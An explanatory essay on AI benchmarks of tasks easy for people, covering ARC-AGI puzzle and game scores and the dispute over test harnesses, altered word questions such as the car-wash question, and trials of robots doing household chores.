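ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI systems for about five years. In 2020, 913 teams entered the first public competition, and the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best result in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started the foundation, usually called ARC Prize, which runs the competitions. Ordinary language models remained poor at the puzzles, and the breakthrough came with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

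ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but longer chains of reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, explains that each step depends on the outcome of the one before. In a harder version of the invented puzzle, each red square might take the colour of whatever it lands on, and squares of the same colour might then join up into a line. A solver would have to work out where everything falls before drawing the line.

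People spend an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The foundation tested the newer puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and calls them 100% solvable. According to AI Engineer's notes on a talk by Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, this means that some people, but not necessarily everyone, solved each puzzle. The average person scores far below 100%, even on the easier ARC-AGI-1, as the figures from Morris and colleagues showed.

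In May 2025 the best commercial models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The winning team in that year's competition, which limits computing power, reached 24%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Games without instructions

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which shape they move or how to win. Models are told only that they are playing a game and should try to win.

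A player therefore has to experiment. In tu93, a game that resembles a maze, the player has to find out how to move, what happens on meeting a guard, and how the patrols move. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. The often repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two in ten people solved each one, though many games had six or more successful players.

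The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* the number that a typical successful person took. Thinking costs nothing. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An AI that completes three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

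This makes the first results easier to interpret. The foundation's April paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at launch, with 0.5%. An AI would get about that score if it completed only the first level, at human speed, in four of the 55 semi-private games used to test commercial models. (The launch version of the paper had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in front with 0.37%. It used a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten human players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes.)

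Scores changed little for a few months. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and then GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto's commentary on that result, called the score terribly low because "humans reliably score >90%", but that is probably wrong for a typical person. OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which the designers made easier than the others. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but an estimate near 50% fits well with a rule that allows games even if eight in ten people fail them.

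### The dispute over the harness

The foundation's policy was to test every model through the same bare interface, without tools. A more elaborate harness can contain so much human knowledge of the games that the score mostly reflects the skill of the harness's author. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation also released a harness that gets a perfect score on the public set by replaying recorded human games.

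In July 2026 OpenAI argued that the bare interface had put its model at a disadvantage. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and that the official harness deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the reasoning and using "compaction", which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

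Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses built for the test, but said that general settings available to every customer were fair if the company reported them and their cost. The headline's claim is doubtful because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the easier public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the semi-private ones.

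When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, the foundation tested it with two setups. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which let Astra keep its private reasoning between moves and compact long records.

| Model | Date | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
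| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score, 99.9%, and says the model "saturates" the test. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

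In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and says a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and regards neither as proof of AGI.

Memory made far more difference than reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. On the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. Compaction may account for much of the gain, since a model with reasoning switched off presumably has little private reasoning to keep. ARC Prize does not report the effects of the two features separately.

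The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people. Someone playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, and a test that wipes this memory measures note-taking as well as the ability to learn. The 99.9% score also doesn't seem to depend on running code, unlike the best BabyVision scores, since ARC Prize describes giving Astra a place to run programs only in a separate trial.

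With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. People are still much cheaper. Testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, while Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game.

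Astra also seems to play differently from people. In its notes, it recorded positions as coordinates and plans in invented shorthand, such as "extend8 to3". In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people who thought aloud as they played relied on prior knowledge, reasoned in qualitative terms and revised their ideas along the way.

### Practice on the format

Developers can make their own practice items for the ARC tests, as they can for BabyVision. With ARC, a model can do this work by inventing thousands of puzzles, solving them and learning from the solutions that a program confirms. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model correctly matched numbers to colours as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. Developers also have a motive to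 train for the tests, since four leading companies reported ARC-AGI scores in their model documentation in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The games should be harder to train for, because the private ones are deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. There is still some reason to doubt the result of Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, in a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. It identified the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's rise to better reasoning, and both explanations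 may be right. Nobody seems to have published a similar check on Astra.

### The selection problem

Suppose a researcher writes puzzles that people find easy, tries them on the best model and keeps the first 100 that it fails. The researcher would have to write about 200 puzzles if the model fails half of them, and about 100,000 if it fails one in a thousand. In both cases, the model scores zero on the finished test. The test proves that gaps exist, but the score doesn't show how common they are. Estimating that requires knowing how many puzzles the researcher discarded, which benchmark papers rarely report.

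Building a test from questions a model got wrong also exaggerates later progress. A model that solves any simple puzzle nine times out of ten, failing only by chance, would score zero on a test made from its failures but about 90% on a second attempt, without having improved. Real failures are less random, but this effect probably accounts for some of the early improvement on any test built this way.

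ARC Prize doesn't seem to select in this crude way. Its stated rules for accepting a game concern human players and random play, not the failures of particular models. The selection happens earlier, in the choice of format. The foundation says its series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, and that it needs each new version because models have caught up with the old one. ARC-AGI-3 was therefore very unlikely to begin with a high score. The 0.5% score of March 2026 showed that models were very bad at learning unfamiliar games through a bare interface, but it didn't show how many other simple tasks they would fail. The same applies to ClockBench, which tests a single skill that models were known to lack.

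A good reply to this objection is that simple tasks that defeat the best models should get harder to find as they become rarer, so the search for them is evidence even when the scores are not. The history of the ARC tests suggests that such tasks are becoming rarer, at least among puzzles on a screen. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 16 months before scores passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if one accepts the adapter score. The tasks also take people longer, having gone from half a minute to five minutes to games that can take 20 minutes. The foundation had to set up its own studio to make the games, and thinking of new ideas was often the hardest part. For its next tests, it is considering open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves, neither of which is easy for most people.

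Chollet had committed to part of this interpretation in advance. In spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, he said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported.

Still, three tests from one organisation are a small sample of the tasks that people find easy and models might fail. Models may be reaching top scores sooner partly because developers are putting more effort into training for famous tests, and a designer who runs out of ideas for grid games may not have looked at clocks, tangled lines or questions about car repairs. A better measure would search for such tasks in the same way every year. A group could pay people who know nothing about AI to write 1,000 tasks that most adults find easy, then publish the share of all 1,000 that the best models fail.

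## Simple word questions with small changes

A low score on a clock test or a grid game gives little idea of why the model failed. Researchers can learn more by taking a question that models usually answer correctly, changing one detail and comparing the answers. Features that both versions share, such as topic, length and answer format, can't explain a difference in the answers. Linguists call two such versions a minimal pair.

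Paired questions also expose right answers that a model gives for the wrong reason. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask models whether to walk or drive to a car wash five minutes away. In one version the user wants the car washed and has to drive, while in the other they only want to pick up a gift card and can walk. A model that always recommends driving would score 100% on a test that contained only the first version, but would get one answer wrong in every pair.

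### Arithmetic with an irrelevant clause

A baker makes 40 rolls on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's rolls are smaller than the rest. How many rolls did the baker make? The answer is 70 because size doesn't affect the count, but a model may subtract five. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes an early test of this kind from 2023, in which Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. In 2024, a group at Apple led by Iman Mirzadeh added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. Critics have often cited the results as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

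However, a clause like the one about small rolls makes the problem longer, adds a number and seems to call for a calculation. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these effects with two more versions of each problem. A clause of similar length without a number made no measurable difference to accuracy, while a purely descriptive clause with a number lowered it by 5 to 7 percentage points and the misleading clause lowered it by about 10. The added number therefore accounts for half to two-thirds of the loss, and the rest comes from how the models interpret the clause.

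Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 had the same weakness in *BanglaMATH* (2025), a test of school mathematics in Bangla. They often reached wrong conclusions when a problem included one to four irrelevant details. Nobody seems to have published a comparable result for the leading models of late 2026.

### Counting letters

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which has three. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the model receives tokens rather than individual letters. To count the r's, the model must rely on what it learned from its training text about how each token is spelled, then add up the r's across tokens.

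This explanation is probably right, but it doesn't predict very well which words a model will get wrong. According to *CharBench* (2025), accuracy depends more on how often the letter occurs in the word than on how the word splits into tokens. Guessing may account for some of that. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models gave the same count for most words, typically "one", which is correct only when the letter occurs once. Llama 3.2 models spread their answers almost evenly. All three families, which date from 2024, scored close to the 33% expected from chance.

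By late 2025 the most advanced chatbots answered the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots of them failing slight variations. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting remark in brackets. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the famous question itself. The screenshots are too few to give a failure rate, and they were picked from a few attempts. But they show why a changed question is more informative than the famous one, since a memorised answer of "three" is wrong for a word with four r's.

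### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one, a girl finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the child is asked what the girl thinks is inside. The right answer is chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that a model that could solve such stories might still answer "chocolate" when the bag was transparent and the girl could see the popcorn.

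To get the new story right, the model has to realise first that people can see into a transparent bag, and then that the girl will believe what she sees rather than the label. A failure at the first step would be a gap in knowledge about bags, not about minds. Adding a sentence that says the girl sees popcorn, for example, could separate the two kinds of failure. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) examines why models fail at such alterations. There don't seem to be any results on the altered stories for 2026 models. Tan and colleagues included ordinary stories about beliefs in their comparison with children, but a model can do well on those and still fail the altered ones.

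### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question similar to Weeraman's repair-shop question went viral. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many chatbots recommended walking, though even then some did not. A 13 February article in the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday, *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), described a test in which ChatGPT recommended walking, while Gemini recommended driving and asked whether the user planned to wash the car by telekinesis.

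The best-known test came from Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 42 of the 53 models chose walking on a single run. When Opper ran every model ten more times, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. Some first answers had been flukes. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but chose walking. GLM-4.7 was wrong on the first run but right in six of the next ten.

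A model that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all ten runs right, so the five perfect scores don't prove perfect reliability.

People get trick questions wrong too. Opper had the crowd-work company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question, and only 71.5% chose driving. Some surely clicked without reading, but if everyone who read the question got it right and the rest guessed, 57% were guessing, which seems like a lot. The closest comparison is the models' single run, in which 11 of 53, or 21%, chose driving. People did much better, but more than a quarter of them got the question wrong, so it is a poor example of something every human knows.

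In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay attributes most failures to small models and to models with "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right in eight of ten runs and the non-reasoning version in none. But the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time, and Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice.

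Some users also complained that the question was unclear because it omitted the car's location, but the option of driving to the car wash implies that the car isn't already there.

### Weighing the distance against the goal

Li and colleagues tried to measure which part of the question the models were responding to. They used six models with downloadable parameters (five versions of Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B), because researchers can read the probability of each possible answer directly from such models. They described a car wash 100 metres away, added the word "Final:" where the answer would begin, and computed

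s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means that the model gives walking a higher probability than driving, and all six models scored positive on all six phrasings of the question. Qwen3.5-27B's average score was 2.2, which makes walking about nine times as probable as driving. The much smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 13.8, which makes walking about a million times as probable.

The researchers then replaced either the phrase about the goal or the phrase about the distance, and recorded how far the score moved. If a new distance moves it by 20 and a new goal by 2, the distance outweighs the goal by a factor of 10. For someone who understands the question the factor should be close to zero, because walking doesn't get the car washed at any distance. They made the replacements in three ways:

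| Replacement | Goal becomes | Distance becomes | Factor, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | (blank) | (blank) | 1.3 to 37.1 |
| Vaguer phrase | "take care of something" | "not far from my home" | 1.2 to 18.7 |
| Contradicting phrase | "buy a coffee" | "100km away from my home" | 8.7 to 38.2 |

The first version of the preprint reported only the range in the last row, 8.7 to 38. This range depends heavily on the choice of phrases. Moving the car wash a thousand times further away is a drastic change, and there is no obvious way to pick an equally drastic change of goal. In a later revision, Li and colleagues treat the factor only as a qualitative ranking. The ranking is consistent, since the distance outweighed the goal for all six models in all three rows.

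The revision also adds a seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B. Its factor was 4.2 with the contradicting phrases, but it still preferred driving in every phrasing, so a large factor doesn't imply a wrong answer. Yet the same model chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. The wording differed, and Li's method measures a preference before the model has written anything, so such a score may be a poor guide to the answers users will read.

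In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. Driving is the right choice for the car wash at any distance, but the models' preferences changed with distance in much the same way for both trips. Qwen3-4B first favoured driving at 1 kilometre for the car wash and at 10 kilometres for coffee, and Qwen3-32B at 2 and 5 kilometres. The models did take the goal into account, but they treated it as one more reason to drive rather than as decisive.

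Two informal polls show the effect of distance in a wider group of models. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 28 of 44 models chose to walk 50 metres. When Opper changed the distance to 8,500 metres, 44 of 46 chose to drive. Many of those models presumably got the right answer only because the walk was long.

### Knowledge that models have but don't use

Models that recommend walking may still know that a car has to be at the car wash. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several prompts. With no added instructions, the model was never right. When told to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time, even though those instructions contained no information about cars. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%.

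The remedy can fail when it is part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that the same kind of instructions produced 100 correct answers out of 100 when used alone. Inside two longer prompts of the sort companies use in products, they produced no correct answers in one and six out of 20 in the other.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) tested newer models for the same problem. Its 1,145 questions ask for a plan or a calculation based on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the impossibility and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, and the other ten models in fewer. When asked about the impossible part on its own, models that had gone along with it often recognized that it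 was impossible.

The selection problem is severe here, since Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote many that it had passed until it failed them. They say that the test does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The scoring is also strict, because an answer that points out the problem with a question but does the calculation anyway counts as a failure. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 21.7% failed this way and another 32.4% never mentioned the problem.

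### Pairs that people have checked

Li and colleagues' revision provides the best evidence on how general the car-wash failure is, partly because it corrects mistakes in their first attempt. The first attempt had 500 prompts about unstated requirements, such as carrying a sofa home on foot or driving on a flat tyre. Its main result was that no model got more than 75% of the prompts right in all ten runs, but this figure combined questions with a hidden requirement and questions without one. The paired versions also differed by ten words on average, so the requirement wasn't the only thing that changed.

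Because of loose matching, the first version wrongly reported that models did about as badly with a weak cue ("about 2 miles away") as with a strong one ("literally 50 meters from my front door"). When Li and colleagues compared only the 19 scenarios that had all three cue strengths, average accuracy rose from 70% with strong cues to 76% with medium and 84% with weak ones.

The new test, CORE-100, uses rebuilt scenarios in which a single small edit removes the requirement and reverses the answer that people prefer. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average. Five trained raters judged each version, and two others checked that only the intended fact had changed. Only 54 of the first 100 scenarios passed, so the complaint about unclear wording is fair for many questions of this type. Judging by its identifier, the car-wash scenario was among those that failed even after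 a rewrite.

In July 2026 Li and colleagues ran ten models on the final 100 pairs, seven times per prompt. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Correct with requirement | Correct without it | Pairs with both right | Correct when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 82 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 81 | 100% |
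| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 63 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 41 | 28% |

The last column covers the 16 scenarios that, like the car wash, require some object to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of these right, but it got all of the scenarios with other kinds of requirement right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (69%) and GPT-OSS-120B (48%) also had trouble with them. The failure held up under human checks, repeated runs and new wording, so it isn't a quirk of one viral question. But it is narrow, and three of the five models in the table rarely showed it.

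All ten models made the opposite mistake more often. When the edit removed the requirement, they frequently still chose the option that was no longer needed, which is like recommending the car to someone who only wants a gift card. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 19 pairs and never missed a real requirement. The raters chose the unnecessary option only about 10% of the time, even though their figure includes scenarios that Li and colleagues later dropped or rewrote. This mistake is usually less serious, since a person who drives to buy a gift card still gets it. But it means that some of the correct answers in the first column reflect a general preference for the more cautious option.

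Stating the requirement raised GPT-5.4's score from 91.6% to 97.0% and Llama 4 Scout's from 80.4% to 96.7%. A control clause of matching length and grammar had almost no effect, so the scores rose because of the added information, not the added length. General advice helped much less than Jo's experiment would suggest. Li and colleagues tried three prompts, including one to think step by step and one to list the necessary conditions first, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations made a model reliably better at telling the two versions apart, and the gain was about four points.

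Evidence on later models is limited. In another undated poll by Opper, GPT-5.5 voted to walk to the car wash, while Claude Opus 4.8 voted to drive, explaining that the car has to be there. Each model voted only once, and the question had by then spread widely online, so training on it may partly explain Claude's correct answer, but not GPT-5.5's wrong one.

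## Trials of robots at everyday physical tasks

Moravec's comparison with a one-year-old was about perception and movement, which the word questions above don't test. Robots have since become very good at some kinds of movement. In 2026 a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. But as the roboticist Wai-keung Fung points out in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), no robot can reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing board. Laundry is harder for robots than running on a predictable track because a T-shirt changes shape as soon as someone picks up a corner.

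Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, draw a similar distinction between moving around and handling objects. Robots that only have to get from place to place already deliver food and inspect underwater pipes commercially. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Moravec's paradox therefore now applies mostly to tasks that involve handling objects.

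### From camera images to motor commands

Most of the robots below run on a vision-language-action model, a multimodal model that produces movements instead of words. A well-known one is π0, built by the company Physical Intelligence. *Household Help* explains that π0 receives encoded pictures from the robot's cameras, a text command and the robot's current state, such as its joint angles. It also receives 50 "action tokens", which at first contain only random numbers. The model revises these tokens several times until they form a short sequence of motor commands. The robot moves, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

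Random numbers may seem a strange place to start. In training, software mixes a sequence of actions *A* from a demonstration with random noise ε:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the actions. At work there is no demonstration to look at, so the model starts from noise and follows its own predictions in small steps. This helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrators picked up a mug by the handle and half by the rim, a model that predicted the average movement would close its gripper somewhere between the two.

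In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on how people usually collect demonstrations for training robots. Someone operates the robot by remote control, often by moving a second copy of it, and repeats a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a model that learns from demonstrations and then improves by practicing real tasks through reinforcement learning.

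### Holson's household challenges

Holson also proposed 15 "Robot Olympics" tasks, such as going through a self-closing door, using a key and turning a sock inside out. Brooks writes that any eight-year-old can do them. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt at the list. The company trained its latest model further on each task it tried, usually with less than nine hours of new data.

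On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. The company gave the same extra training to an ordinary vision-language model that had never controlled a robot. That model never succeeded and got only 9% of the way. Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected* reports that the company's robot completed 11 of Holson's 15 challenges within three months, though he had expected them to last for years.

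The tasks described as "completed" fail about half the time. The company ran and scored the trial itself, and it gives averages without the number of attempts. The robots also seem to have practised on the objects they were tested with. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it was trained on that lock. They found no demonstration with any other lock.

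Videos of single successes are even weaker evidence. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes, and viewers don't see the other nine. Rivière and Denain add that companies often speed up the footage, by as much as ten times for tidying. Physical Intelligence itself says that even impressive demonstrations typically depend on one environment, often with training data from the same scene. For example, Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids opening doors, hanging up clothes and making a bed in under two minutes. Their model, Helix 02, needed data from the places where it would later work, so the video is little evidence of how well the robots would do in an unfamiliar bedroom.

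### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's next trial, in September 2026, was much better. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the design. A new model, Helix 2.5, controlled a humanoid in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where Figure had collected no data. The company trained the model for three tasks elsewhere, then left it unchanged for the whole trial. It checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for those tasks, and it fixed the scoring rules in advance:

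- **Tidying:** put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy.
- **Folding:** bring the four corners of each towel together to within an inch, in at most three minutes.
- **Making the bed:** get the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed, with the cloth smooth and at most a minute for each pillow and each side.

Partial results earned nothing, and any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety counted as a failure. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports. A second version had the same training for the three tasks but not the earlier training on Index, Figure's collection of videos of human behaviour. It managed only 9%. (Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives 8.3%.)

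With 420 attempts, chance alone would leave the true success rate between about 52% and 61%. The real uncertainty is larger because attempts in the same home have the same furniture and lighting. The strict scoring also understates how well the robot handled individual toys. If it tidied all 14 toys in 56% of attempts, and each toy had the same independent chance of failure, it would have tidied any given toy about 96% of the time.

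The three chores were not new to the robot, although the rooms were. Each chore made up no more than 1.9% of Index, but people had uploaded over 16 million videos for the collection by late August, and 1.9% of those would be about 300,000.

Figure ran this trial too, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. The company also cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The trial apparently had no human baseline, and some six-year-olds would probably fail the towel test, so the comparison with children is based on general impressions rather than measurement.

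The results were less impressive when a reporter in Shenzhen booked a wheeled robot called Quanta X1 Pro to clean a flat for The Straits Times' *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*. The robot came with a housekeeper and an engineer. It straightened chairs, put away two pairs of shoes after dropping one, and folded four garments, two of which took nearly nine minutes each. It failed to pull a full bag out of the bin. The engineer had to help it over the doorstep and twice fix a loose wire. The housekeeper cleaned the rest of the flat.

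### The same tasks for several models

A success rate means little without a comparison, because an easier set of tasks raises it as surely as a better robot does. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* put several models through the same four tasks on real robots: cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) gives these averages:

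| Model | Standard setting | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | about 72% | about 58% |
| ACT | 48% | 5% |
| OpenVLA and RDT-1B | about 13% | 6–7% |

ACT is a much smaller model that learns only by imitating demonstrations. It did far better than two of the large models in the standard setting, but it could do almost nothing with objects it had not seen. Large-scale training therefore seems to matter most for unfamiliar objects, which fits the result from Figure's 30 homes. However, it does not guarantee success with them, as the results for OpenVLA and RDT-1B show.

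ACT's results also show how much success depends on the choice of tasks. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes over 800 attempts by seven models, each lasting 90 seconds, in a standard box that other laboratories can copy. ACT succeeded in 18% of these trials on familiar tasks and 8% on changed ones. It folded a towel in two of five familiar trials and never stacked the blocks. Results vary even more in simulated tests. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) reports that π0.5, a successor to π0, scored 96.9% on a test called LIBERO and 41.4% on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, after the same small number of demonstrations. Within RoboCasa, it scored 57.8% on doors and drawers but 21.5% on picking things up and putting them down.

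Picking up unfamiliar objects is the only skill on this list that companies already sell robots to do. Rivière and Denain report that warehouse robots handle thousands of kinds of items, and that roboticists put their reliability above 99%. But the companies design the warehouses around the robots, and many of the items can be lifted with a suction cup. Handling clothes is harder. Nobody seems to have published a trial of a robot dressing itself or a child, though robots can do some separate parts of the task. A ByteDance system threads shoelaces through eyelets with 83% success, but takes about five times as long as a person.

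### Where the attempts go wrong

Sometimes a robot's hardware makes a task impossible, regardless of training. Physical Intelligence's robot could not turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside, and it needed a metal tool to peel an orange. Quanta could not wash dishes because its hands were not waterproof.

Most failures must have causes other than the hardware. Figure changed only the earlier training and kept the same robot design, and success rose from 9% to 56%, so the hardware was capable of at least that much. Physical Intelligence's comparison supports the same conclusion. But neither experiment shows whether the training improved the robot's perception, planning or control of movement.

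Tests that record how far a robot gets are more informative than those that record only whether it succeeds. *X2Real* (2026) reports tests of four models on simulated tabletop tasks. One, DreamZero, completed under 5% of the tasks but earned 34 points out of 100 for progress. The models often took sensible early steps but failed at the last ones, which required precision. Random changes to the conditions lowered the success rate of the strongest model, the researchers' own, from 53.9% to 34.3%, but its progress score fell only from 67.3 to 56.6.

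General-purpose models that control a robot directly show a similar pattern. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 76 of 182 manipulation assignments and Claude Fable completed 45, with nine missing results for Fable counted as failures. Every model also failed all eight attempts at finding a target and sitting down on it. In seven attempts, Gemini 4 Argon found the target, came within 20 cm of it and tried to sit, but failed at this final movement. Fable never found the target.

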